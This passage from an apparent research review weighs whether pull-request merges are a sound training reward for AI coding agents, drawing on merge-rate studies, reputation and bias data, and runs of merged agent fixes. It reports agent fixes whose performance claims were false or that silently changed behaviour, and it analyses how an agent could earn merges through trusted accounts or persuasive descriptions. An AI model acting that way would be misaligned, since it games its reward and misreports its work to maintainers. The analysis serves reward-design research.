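The clarity of the text and the request's metadata were among the most influential features in these models. This removes the timing problem, but a well-written description can accompany good code without being the reason for a merge. Pansuriya and colleagues could predict the number of comments and the time to merge only modestly well. They think reviewers' availability and each team's habits play a major role in both. If so, a long wait is often weak evidence about the code.

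### What changes when agents write the code

Raw merge rates are a poor way to rank agents because developers use different agents in different projects. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, adjusted for this in popular Python projects, using pull requests submitted up to 20 November 2025. Like Zhang and colleagues, they gave each project its own baseline. They also included as variables which agent was used and how far the project was into its use of agents. The raw rates below come from their counts of merged and rejected requests.

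| Agent | Closed requests | Raw merge rate | Adjusted merge probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 191 | 79% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 5,954 | 91% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 521 | 55% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 1,218 | 70% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 38% | 43.0% |

The adjusted figure estimates how often an agent's requests would succeed in a project with a typical baseline. Codex drops by 17 points and loses first place, which suggests that many of its requests went to projects that accept most agent work. Cursor and Copilot also swap places, but the difference between their adjusted figures could easily be due to chance.

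Claude Code's figure is thin evidence of superior performance, though Mazloomzadeh and colleagues interpret it that way. Its 191 pull requests came from only 22 projects, and its lead over Codex is not statistically significant, although its leads over the other three agents are. The model also doesn't control for task difficulty or for whether developers merged their own agent's work, and it doesn't cover agents released in 2026.

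Merge probabilities barely changed as projects gained experience with agents. They were 65.4% in the first quarter of a project's period of agent use and 67.7% in the last, and no difference between quarters was statistically significant.

*Merged, Not Measured* shows that a predictor can matter less once a better one is added to the model. Using 1,102 closed performance fixes, the study added groups of features one at a time and tracked the pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the average merge rate and approaches 1 as predictions become perfect. Basic controls gave 0.053. Adding the agent's identity raised this to 0.106, and six features of the description's style added only 0.013. The final model reached 0.232, with the largest improvement coming from the repository's history, including its earlier merge rate for agent requests.

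*Merged, Not Measured* found that projects with more stars appeared much less likely to accept a fix, with an odds ratio of 0.58. After adjusting for the project's earlier merge rate, the ratio was 0.98, or practically no effect, because popularity had been a proxy for how the project treated agents.

Yoshioka and colleagues' models for individual agents predicted acceptance better when the agent submitted requests through a developer's account. The AUC was 0.997 for Codex, 0.969 for Cursor and 0.904 for Claude Code, which all work this way, but only 0.810 for Devin and 0.775 for Copilot, which have their own bot accounts. A developer can't be both submitter and integrator of a request that a bot opened, so whether the two are the same person is much less useful for predicting acceptance for Devin and Copilot. The gap suggests that the near-perfect scores come largely from recognising self-merges.

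Comparing pull requests from the same developer in the same project removes many of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which projects merged Claude Code pull requests less often than human ones from the same developers. The developer's reputation and the project's general openness can't easily explain that gap. The code might be worse, but developers may also give agents different tasks, or reviewers may review agent work more strictly.

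### Reviewer engagement

Nachuma and Zibran found that a review was the strongest correlate of a merge. Their model also included the agent, the size of the change, the number of commits, any changes to tests, and force pushes, which rewrite a pull request's earlier commits. Force pushes were associated with fewer merges. The number of commits and changes to tests had no significant association with merging after accounting for reviews and force pushes.

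A formal review can include an approval, and many projects require an approval before a merge. In those projects, the review is part of the decision the model predicts, so a correlation between reviews and acceptance doesn't show that more attention from reviewers would get more agent code accepted.

Another result from the same model makes the causal reading less plausible. Among pull requests that received a review, a longer wait for the first review was associated with a higher chance of a merge. Delaying a review is unlikely to improve an agent's code, and Nachuma and Zibran attribute the association to how projects prioritise their work.

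Other measures of engagement have no consistent relationship with acceptance. Gousios and colleagues found that 84% of pull requests with comments on specific lines of code were merged, about the same as for all requests. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, having any comments lowered the odds of a merge. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment raised the odds by 2.7% for human requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent requests, perhaps because a long discussion of an agent's work means much of it needs correcting. A comment can be praise, a question or a list of faults, so the number of comments is a poor guide to the reviewer's opinion.

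### Which view gains, and how to test it

These results most support the view that a merge reflects the author and the project. Who integrates the request and how the project has treated similar ones predict the outcome much better than any property of the code that these studies measure. The other views remain plausible because decisions also vary with whether the build fails, which is a direct but imperfect sign of whether the code works. Most of the models include no other measure of correctness, so we can't use them to estimate how much correctness matters.

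An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. Researchers would first agree on terms with several projects, then prepare two versions of each change, one sound and one with a hidden defect. They would randomly choose which version to submit, whether to submit it under a core member's name or an unknown one, and whether a reviewer was assigned within a day. Maintainers would know about the experiment but not which requests belonged to it, and a final check would keep defective code out of the real software.

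Because each condition would be assigned at random, a difference in merge rates could be attributed to the code, the name or the attention. Detecting a change from 75% to 85% takes about 250 requests in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Each condition splits the whole set in half, so about 500 requests would be enough to estimate all three effects. If an unknown name lowered the merge rate more than a defect did, the author's identity would affect merge decisions as well as predict them.

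A project could test the effect of reviewer attention on merge rates without planting code. It would promptly assign reviewers to a random half of its incoming agent pull requests, leave the rest in the normal queue, and compare the two groups' merge rates after a fixed period.

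## How the author's reputation and identity affect the decision

A maintainer who opens a pull request on GitHub sees the sender's username and picture, and can reach their past work with one click. Many studies have tested whether this information changes the decision. Most compare merge rates between groups of people who also submit different code, so a gap can come from the code, from what the maintainer sees about the sender, or from both.

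### Connections to the project

Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, analysed 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 active projects, which accepted 72% of them. They recorded a social connection if the submitter followed the person who closed the request, which means signing up for updates on that person's activity. They measured prior interaction as the submitter's earlier activity in the project, such as the number of comments, issues and pull requests. They counted a request as including tests if any changed file had "test" in its path.

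The table gives odds ratios from their full model, which also accounts for the project's age, popularity and team size. The last column applies each ratio to a request that would otherwise have a 70% chance of being merged.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter follows the person who closes the request | 2.87 | 87% |
| Submitter can commit directly to the project | 1.64 | 79% |
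| More prior interaction | 1.36 | 76% |
| More followers | 1.18 | 73% |
| Request includes tests | 1.17 | 73% |
| More lines changed | 0.74 | 63% |

For the three features that start with "more", the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The others are yes-or-no features, so following and including tests can be compared fairly. Following has a much stronger association with a merge.

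However, the ratio for following varies between models. It was 1.35 in a model with only features of the request, 3.64 after Tsay and colleagues added the submitter's standing, and 2.87 after they added features of the project. They also don't list following among the measures whose values were fixed before the decision, so some contributors may have followed a maintainer after a merge. Prior interaction is stronger evidence because it comes before the request and requires participation, which following someone does not.

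The quality of the pull requests could explain part of both associations. Someone who has spent a year in a project's discussions knows which changes it wants and how its code fits together, so their pull requests are probably better. This can't be ruled out, because the model's only measures of the code are its size and whether a file path contains "test". The comparison between 2.87 and 1.17 therefore doesn't show that maintainers care more about friendship than correctness.

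Prior interaction may also change what a discussion means. Tsay and colleagues suggest that reviewers debate whether to accept a newcomer's change but discuss how to improve a regular contributor's. They report that discussion hardly reduced the chance of a merge for people with a long history in the project, but their coefficients imply a smaller difference. One standard deviation more discussion multiplies the odds of a merge by 0.45 for a submitter with average prior interaction, and by 0.52 for one whose prior interaction is a standard deviation above average.

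### Gender

In *Gender differences and bias in open source*, Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017) found that GitHub projects merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. Among outsiders, who were neither owners nor collaborators of the project, the rates were 62.1% for women and 60.7% for men. GitHub doesn't ask users for their gender, so they looked up users' email addresses on Google+, a social network where people stated theirs. They found a gender for 1.4 million users, about 35% of the GitHub profiles with an email address.

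Terrell and colleagues then tested whether acceptance rates differed when a maintainer could see the submitter's gender. They treated gender as visible if the profile had a picture and a name that software could confidently classify, and as hidden if the profile had GitHub's automatically generated image, the software could not classify the name, and no one on a small student panel could guess the gender. Among outsiders, women's acceptance rate was 12.0% lower when their gender was visible, while men's was 3.8% lower. Among insiders, women's acceptance rate was about the same either way, perhaps because insiders already know each other.

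The drop for men suggests that visible and hidden profiles differ in more than gender. People who upload a photo and use their real name may work on different projects or have different levels of experience. If those differences affect men and women equally, gender could explain about two-thirds of the women's drop.

The gap was much smaller when Terrell and colleagues matched women's and men's requests on size, file type, links to issues, and the submitter's role and number of earlier requests. Among outsiders, men and women then had similar acceptance rates when their gender was hidden, and the men's rate was 1.2% higher when it was visible. For comparison, doubling the number of changed files from 10 to 20 was associated with a 2.0% lower rate in the same data.

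The matching didn't include the project or the maintainer who decided, so it can't rule out that women sent more of their work to strict projects. It also couldn't include code quality. Terrell and colleagues suggest that women who contribute to open source may be more skilled than the average man there, because less skilled women leave the field earlier. In that case, women could face a higher standard even if their merge rate equaled men's.

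The method also leaves out everyone without a Google+ profile. A maintainer may know the gender behind a "hidden" profile from an email or an earlier conversation, and software misclassifies some names. If these mistakes are random, they make the measured effect of visibility smaller than the real one.

### Perceived ethnicity and country

*On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan, 2021) used the Name-Prism software to predict which US census category a developer's name suggests. This measures what a maintainer might assume from the name, not how the developer identifies. The study excluded pull requests that submitters had integrated themselves and names that the software could not classify with at least 80% confidence, which left 1.4 million requests.

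The odds of a merge were 0.90 times as high for names perceived as Asian or Pacific Islander as for names perceived as White, and 0.94 times as high for names perceived as Hispanic. If the White group's raw acceptance rate of 82.6% is the baseline, these ratios correspond to acceptance rates of 81.0% and 81.7%. The ratio for names perceived as Black was 0.95, but this estimate is based on at most about 3,000 pull requests and could easily be due to chance. Perceived ethnicity explained 0.6% of the variation in outcomes.

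Nadri and colleagues found larger differences when they considered the submitter and integrator together. The odds of a merge for a submitter with a Hispanic name were 75% higher if the integrator's name was also Hispanic rather than White. For a submitter with an Asian or Pacific Islander name, the odds were 36% higher if the integrator's name was from the same group rather than White. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would colleagues at the same company agreeing on a change before one of them submits it. The model accounts for whether the two live in the same country, but not for a shared employer or language. It also includes no tests, build results or other direct evidence about the code.

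Acceptance also varies with the submitter's country. Rastogi, Nagappan and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Geographical Location and Evaluation of Developer Contributions in GitHub*, studied 70,740 pull requests from the 17 most active countries. Switzerland and Japan had some of the highest acceptance rates, and China and Germany had some of the lowest. Whether a country was English-speaking did not explain the differences. For every country but one, acceptance was higher when the integrator came from the same country as the submitter.

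In the data from Nadri and colleagues, the odds of a merge were 0.81 times as high when the submitter and integrator were from different countries as when they were from the same country. That would lower an 82.6% chance of a merge to 79.4%, a bigger change than for either ethnic group. But the odds ratio was also 0.81 when at least one person's country was unknown, so a maintainer's reaction to a visibly foreign contributor is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

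### Machine authorship

Bots sent pull requests long before language models could write whole changes. Wyrich and colleagues (2021) reported that projects merged 37% of bot requests and 73% of human ones, an odds ratio of about 0.22. The gap is weak evidence that maintainers distrust bots, because bots do different work. A bot that updates library versions may close its own request when a newer version comes out, so the request is recorded as unmerged even though nobody rejected it.

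Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared agent and human pull requests from the same developers in the same repositories. They found the agent requests by searching for descriptions containing "Generated with Claude Code", submitted between February and April 2025 to repositories with at least 10 stars. They sampled an equal number of human requests, going back up to ten months further where necessary. Projects merged 475 of the 567 agent requests (83.8%) and 516 of the 567 human ones (91.0%), an odds ratio of 0.51.

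Although the same developers submitted both the agent and human requests, differences in the work could still explain the gap in merge rates. The agent requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human ones. In a sample of merged requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 39.9% of the agent requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. A maintainer who ignored whether an agent wrote the code might still reject more of the agent requests because they are larger and more often combine several purposes.

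The recorded reasons don't show how many agent pull requests were rejected out of distrust. Of the 92 rejected, 59 had no explanation, and distrust could account for many of those or none. Five existed only to trigger automated checks and were never meant to be merged. Only one was explicitly closed for lack of confidence in AI-generated code, and its own contributor closed it. Some projects also have rules against AI contributions, which would lower the merge rate for agent pull requests regardless of the code.

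The sample also includes only agent work that a developer disclosed, and some of the "human" requests may contain undisclosed agent code. The requests date from the first months after Claude Code's release, so the gap may differ in size for later agents.

### When reputation is good evidence

It can be reasonable for a maintainer to favour familiar contributors. Reviewing a change properly takes time, and a contributor's past work is evidence about their next change. Tsay and colleagues argue that a project manager who knows a contributor may assume that they have already run the tests and followed the project's style, so there is less to check.

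Bayes' rule shows how the same code can deserve different decisions. Let $E$ be the result of a quick look that finds no problem. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid E)}{P(\text{flawed} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{sound})}{P(E \mid \text{flawed})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the change is sound before anyone reads it. The maintainer estimates these odds from the author's record. The second fraction measures how much the maintainer learns from the quick look.

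Suppose a regular contributor and a newcomer send the same fix for the empty configuration file. In the maintainer's experience, 90% of the regular's changes are sound, compared with 60% of newcomers' changes. A sound change passes a quick look 90% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time, so passing triples the odds that a change is sound. If the fix passes, those odds rise from 9 to 27 for the regular (a 96% chance) and from 1.5 to 4.5 for the newcomer (an 82% chance).

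If merging a flawed change harms the project nine times as much as merging a sound one helps it, the maintainer should merge only when the odds that a change is sound are above 9 to 1. She therefore merges the regular's fix and declines the newcomer's identical one, and neither decision is a mistake.

She could also review the newcomer's fix thoroughly. If sound changes pass a thorough review 90% of the time and flawed ones 5% of the time, passing multiplies the odds that the fix is sound by 18. Those odds then reach 27, the same as for the regular's fix after a quick look. The regular's record saves her the time a thorough review would take.

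Using an author's identity to predict code quality is easiest to defend when it means the person's own record in the project. A maintainer may also remember how an agent's earlier changes to the repository turned out. The defence is much harder to apply to gender. Projects merged women's requests more often than men's overall, so those merge rates give a maintainer no reason to expect worse code from a woman.

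### Why the same evidence makes a poor reward

An author's record helps a maintainer with limited time make good merge decisions. But a reward label for training should reflect whether the particular change was good, and the author's record doesn't make the code the agent has just written any better.

The same example shows what happens when a merge counts as a reward of 1 and the maintainer has time only for a quick look. The last row adds a contributor whose changes are sound 99% of the time. The maintainer would merge this person's work even after noticing an apparent problem, because the odds that the change is sound would still be about 14 to 1.

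| Author's past changes that were sound | Average reward for a sound change | Average reward for a flawed change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

A flawed change under the regular's name receives an average reward of 0.3, while a sound change under the newcomer's name receives none. An agent that submits through either the newcomer's account or the most trusted account gets the same reward whether its code is sound or flawed. The label carries information about the code only in the middle row, where the maintainer is unsure enough for a quick look to change her mind.

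A reward for a single merge credits the latest change, even when a reputation built by the agent's earlier good work helped get it merged. Rewarding that reputation would be fair if training credited the earlier changes instead. The reputation also belongs to an account or product name, so a new version of the model can inherit trust that an older version earned, including on tasks where the new version is worse.

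Developers can remove some of the distortion by subtracting the merge rate expected for the author and project from the reward. In the example, the regular's overall merge rate is 84%. After subtracting it, a sound change earns 0.06 on average and a flawed one loses 0.54, so the regular is no longer rewarded for reputation alone. This doesn't help with the other two rows, where sound and flawed changes still receive the same reward.

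Reviewers can also miss more defects when they trust an author more. Tsay and colleagues note that anything that makes a change easier to assess also lowers the chance that the project manager finds its flaws. As an agent's reputation improves, a growing share of its flawed changes could receive positive labels. Its merge rate would rise, and a developer who watched only that rate might conclude that the code had improved.

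### Identical changes under different names

Researchers could separate the effect of a name from differences in the work by randomly assigning names, possibly including an agent's account, to identical changes. A different maintainer would judge each copy, since one person would recognise a change they had already seen. Terrell and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which 243 scholars rated research abstracts under male or female author names and gave those with male names higher marks for scientific quality.

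If the copies had equal merge rates, the associations in the observational studies would have to come mostly from differences in the submitted work. A developer could then use merge labels with little adjustment for the author. If the rates differed, the gap would measure how much the author's name affects the reward for the same code.

A gap in merge rates alone wouldn't show whether maintainers were prejudiced or were sensibly taking contributors' past work into account. To find out, the researchers could also vary how much evidence comes with each change. In the Bayesian example, the regular's fix is 15 percentage points more likely to be sound than the newcomer's after a quick look, but only 3 points more likely after a thorough review. If maintainers reason this way, the gap should nearly close when a change arrives with a convincing independent review. If the gap stayed the same size,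 it would be hard to defend as a response to uncertainty.

Smaller effects take more pull requests to detect. With the usual significance level and power, about 330 requests per group would be enough to detect a gap like the one between acceptance rates of 83.8% for agent work and 91.0% for human work. Detecting a 1.2-point gender gap at acceptance rates near 61% would take about 26,000 per group. A few cooperating projects could therefore measure the effect of an agent's name, but probably not an effect as small as the one Terrell and colleagues found for gender.

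## Whether a merge shows that the change works

A maintainer who favours familiar names might still merge mostly working code. When merged code doesn't do what its description claims, or does harm, the merge is a false positive label. Measuring how often this happens requires building each project and running the change. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for a sample of performance fixes, which are changes meant to make software faster or use less memory. These fixes suit the question because their descriptions contain measurable claims. Ordinary tests can't settle those claims because they check a program's output and pass whether or not the program got faster.

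### Selecting the fixes

The researchers started from the 71,677 pull requests in the curated table of AIDev version 4. A text filter scored each title and description for language typical of performance work and kept 7,660. Two language models checked each of these against written criteria, and a third resolved their disagreements. The main change had to remove an inefficiency in the running product, so a faster test pipeline did not count. This left 1,613 requests. Two of the researchers independently classified all of them, and a colleague decided the cases where they differed. They confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. Audits of the discarded requests suggest that the text filter missed about a tenth of the performance fixes.

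Six agents wrote the fixes: Copilot (488), Codex (438), Devin (147), Cursor (112), Claude Code (60) and Jules (17). Projects had merged 625 and rejected 480, and the other 157 were still open. For each fix, the researchers recorded the cause of the slowness, the remedy, how widely the change spread across files, whether the description reported a measurement, and what any changed tests checked. Agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

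### Running merged and rejected fixes

The researchers chose 30 of the 216 merged fixes that changed a test file. They built each project before and after the fix, then ran the same operation 12 times on each version at each of three sizes. The smallest size came from the pull request's own test, and the largest was either the size in the pull request's claim or the largest practical one. They judged each fix by its results at the largest size.

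Of the 30 fixes, 18 delivered an improvement, 3 were faster but by less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. One fix to java-util, a Java library, replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search. It ran 4.8 times faster with 600 keys but 9% slower with four, the number used in the fix's own test.

The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a change in behaviour that the description did not mention. Ten of these fixes failed or returned a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. The java-util search could miss a key if a program had added keys in descending order. A rate limiter, which restricts how often each client can call a service, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

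The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have exposed these problems. They ran on the old code in 28 of the 30 cases and passed in 17 of those. Only two of the 30 cases had tests that failed because the old code was slow. A test can miss slow code if its time limit is too generous. For example, the new test in a Copilot fix to the build tool rsbuild, which is outside this sample, allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds.

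Between 14 and 25 of the 30 merges were false positives, depending on how far the groups overlap, if we count every fix that missed its claim, brought no gain or changed behaviour without saying so. That is a high rate, but the researchers picked fixes that were practical to build and run in isolation. They warn that this favours small changes, whose gains vanish most easily. Even if a sample of 30 were random, 18 successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 42% to 75%.

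The sample of rejected fixes consisted of 30 whose descriptions reported a measurement, and 23 of these ran. The claim held in 6 cases, partly held in 4 and failed in 13. Six of the failures made the program slower, including an rsbuild fix that claimed a speed-up of two to seven times but took 2.5 times as long on a large input. Maintainers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of all rejected requests, so there is little sign that they rejected these fixes because the claims were false. The six fixes whose claims held may be false negatives, although a project can have other reasons to reject a change that makes its program faster.

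Comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23 does not show that maintainers recognise working fixes, because the two experiments differ too much.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for inclusion | Changed a test and was practical to run | Reported a measurement |
| Runs of each version | 12 at each of three sizes | 3 |
| Standard for a numerical claim | Significant gain of at least 5% that reaches the claimed figure | At least half the claimed gain |
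| Met the standard | 18 of 30 | 6 of 23 |

A fix with a claimed speedup of 3x and an actual speedup of 2.1x would pass the standard for rejected fixes but probably fail the standard for merged ones. The workloads also differ, because a language model had to generate the workload for 16 of the 23 rejected fixes.

Without knowing how often rejected fixes work, we can't tell whether training only on merged fixes improves the data. If 60% of both merged and rejected fixes work, discarding the rejected ones doesn't change the share of working fixes in the training data. If 60% of merged fixes work but only 20% of rejected ones do, discarding the rejected ones raises that share from 43% to 60%, at the study's merge rate. Applying the stricter procedure to random samples of merged and rejected fixes would show which case is closer to the truth. About 100 fixes in each group would be enough to detect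 a difference between 60% and 40%.

### What separated merged from rejected fixes

The study's models of merge decisions include variables for the agent, the repository's history, the shape of the edit, and any new machinery the edit adds. The table shows how well the models fit after adding each group of variables.

| Variables added | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Controls, including tests, attached measurements and size | 0.053 |
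| Agent and style of description | 0.119 |
| Shape of the edit, including the share of deleted lines | 0.144 |
| Whether the fix adds new machinery, such as a shared cache | 0.145 |
| Repository's history with agents and author's standing | 0.232 |

The two groups that describe the edit together add 0.026, and the last group adds 0.087. The last group includes the author's relationship to the project, as recorded by GitHub, and the project's earlier merge rate. Projects merged 77% of fixes from owners' accounts and 6% of fixes from accounts with no recorded association, though the 6% is based on only 48 fixes. For an agent's bot account, "no association" means that the project has not yet merged any of the account's pull requests, so this relationship and the earlier merge rate partly measure the same thing.

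Fixes with tests or attached measurements were not detectably more likely to be merged. Projects merged 55% of fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't. Rejected fixes reported measurements slightly more often than merged ones, but that difference was no longer significant once the model accounted for the agent and the project's history. However, few of the tests checked speed, and the model had no variable for whether a fix worked.

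It is hard to tell from the pull request itself whether a change works. Dautovi and Wu asked two people to judge whether 25 pull requests contained evidence that verified the change. Their agreement was weak, at 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dautovi and Wu also built an automated judge, which matched the final human labels between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of evidence. This was below the 80% minimum they had set.

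One property of the code, deleted lines as a share of all changed lines, did consistently predict whether a fix was merged. This share is near 0.5 for a fix that rewrites code in place and near 0 for one that only adds code. It was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. Merged fixes had the higher share for each of the three largest agents and in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. In repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, the share made no detectable difference, perhaps because those projects rejected most agent work regardless of the code.

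The researchers found a stronger signal in a blind comparison of 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same repository. They gave a Claude Opus model the titles, descriptions, file lists and parts of the edits, but not the outcomes, and asked which fix it would merge. It picked the merged one 33 times. Choosing the fix with the higher share of deleted lines would have been right 24 times, and choosing the smaller fix 23 times. The model's explanations were mostly about readability, exaggerated claims and unnecessary complexity.

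This counts against the claim that content doesn't matter. Neither the project's history nor the choice of agent can explain the result, because both were the same within each pair. The study's conclusion that outcomes do not track the "coded content" of a fix therefore applies only to the features its researchers coded, which missed something a careful reader could see. However, the merged version may include improvements made during review, and the model may have seen these public pull requests in training. The model also didn't run the code, so its success shows that maintainers prefer fixes that read well, which may not be the ones that work.

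### Merges without human review

Many merges leave no sign that anyone read the change. Developers merged 306 of the performance fixes that agents had submitted through their accounts. They merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment or review from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store the results of a calculation for reuse, but it never set the stored value it checked, so the library repeated the calculation every time it drew from decoded audio.

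*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) counted reviews for the 33,596 pull requests from popular projects in AIDev. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, about 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 15.9% had some human participation in the review. A maintainer may read a change without commenting, so these figures don't measure how many changes went unread. The rates also depend heavily on the project. In repositories that supplied both agent and human requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

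However, people who comment on a pull request aren't always evaluating the change. In those shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human requests. Some comments from human accounts are also automated. *Merged, Not Measured* found that at crewAI, a framework for building agents, 220 of 283 agent requests had a comment from a maintainer's account saying that "a crew of AI Agents" had written the review.

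An AI review isn't equivalent to a human one. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The gap may partly reflect which requests people choose to review.

Formal approval is closer to a real decision. *Merged, Not Measured* compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all from Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent requests and 53% of the human ones, and projects merged about 95% of the approved requests in both groups. They also merged 12% of the unapproved agent requests and 61% of the unapproved human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work. Unreviewed merges are therefore common for human code too.

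One case from crewAI shows how much approval can matter. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it described as duplicating information in the model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

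Review habits may have changed since AIDev's data ends. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human requests. But for 40.1% of agent requests, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had launched the agent. The comparable figure for human requests was 21.5%. Whether agent work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

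### Defects that appear after the merge

Performance fixes are a narrow category, and most defects in other merged changes are harder to measure. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for known problems without running it, before and after 1,210 merged agent bug fixes in Python projects. Of these fixes, 190 (15.7%) introduced new issues, 1,190 in total. Most concerned maintainability and only 48 were classed as bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating, and about half were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments. The study had no human comparison group, and a scan doesn't show whether the original bug is gone.

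Another approach is to check whether merged changes later needed repair. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for later fixes that edited the same files within 30 days, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each one corrected the earlier change. They confirmed such a fix for 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

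The 4.5% rate of follow-up fixes is far below the 14 in 30 merged performance fixes that made undisclosed changes to behaviour. The samples differ, and so do the faults each method can detect. A follow-up fix is counted only if someone notices the fault and corrects it within a month, whereas generated tests can reveal faults that users may never encounter. The real rate of harmful merges probably lies between the two.

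Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a repository, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix. In Yoshioka and colleagues' models, Codex and Copilot pull requests with more commits were more likely to be merged. A reward model that learned to favour extra commits could therefore favour changes that need fixing.

Developers might instead take back part of the reward when someone later edits the merged lines. This is risky because whether an agent's code seems to change sooner than human code can depend on the statistical method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged requests and repeated the analysis under different measurement choices. Across repositories, Devin's lines changed sooner than human lines in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every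 line as independent, but in only three after the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Reverts and edits can also lead to different conclusions. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which no agent's merged code changed more than human code, although projects reverted Devin's requests more often.

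### How the four views read the evidence

People who treat the maintainer's decision as the standard can point to the blind comparison, which suggests that projects do choose between better-written and worse-written code. They can also argue that a maintainer may reasonably merge a fix with no measurable gain because the new code is simpler. Neither argument applies when a developer merges a broken fix after four minutes. Their view is easier to defend for changes that someone other than the author approved, but these made up only 28% of the merged performance fixes.

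The repository's history and the crewAI case both support the view that a merge mainly records the author and the project. But the strongest form of this view, that the code makes no difference, can't explain 33 correct choices out of 40. The view does support comparing merged and rejected work within the same project, which removes much of the distortion and keeps the information about the code.

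Those who treat the merge as one noisy signal among several can't remove the error from unchecked merges by collecting more data, because an agent can earn such merges with convincing descriptions. Dropping self-merges made within an hour would remove a third of the positive labels in the performance data, though some of the developers who made them may have tested the code before opening the request. Confirmed follow-up fixes could correct a few more labels, but they arrive late and miss faults that nobody notices.

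The failed performance claims favour the fourth view, which puts running the code first. They also show that the tests submitted with a change aren't enough. A reward that required a test to fail on the old code and pass on the new would have had a usable speed test for at most two of the 30 merged fixes. Rewarding real speed-ups would require separate benchmarks, and generated tests to catch changes in behaviour. The study limited each rejected fix to 30 minutes in a small container, which is practical for a sample but would take a lot of compute over the thousands of attempts in a training run.

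## Whether the same change would be merged twice

A merge label partly records chance if another maintainer, or the same one a month later, would have decided differently. The most direct test is to resubmit changes that a project has already merged. METR did this in March 2026 as part of a larger study of code written by agents.

### METR's blind review

METR studied whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the benchmark checks each patch with tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

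The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of the human-written changes the projects had merged for the issues in the study.

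METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They saw several attempts at the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient in later rounds.

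The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, with around 85% of the patches rated 80% or higher. METR treated 68% as the best score an agent could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Averaged over the models, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

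Together, these two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the agent patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the golden patches.

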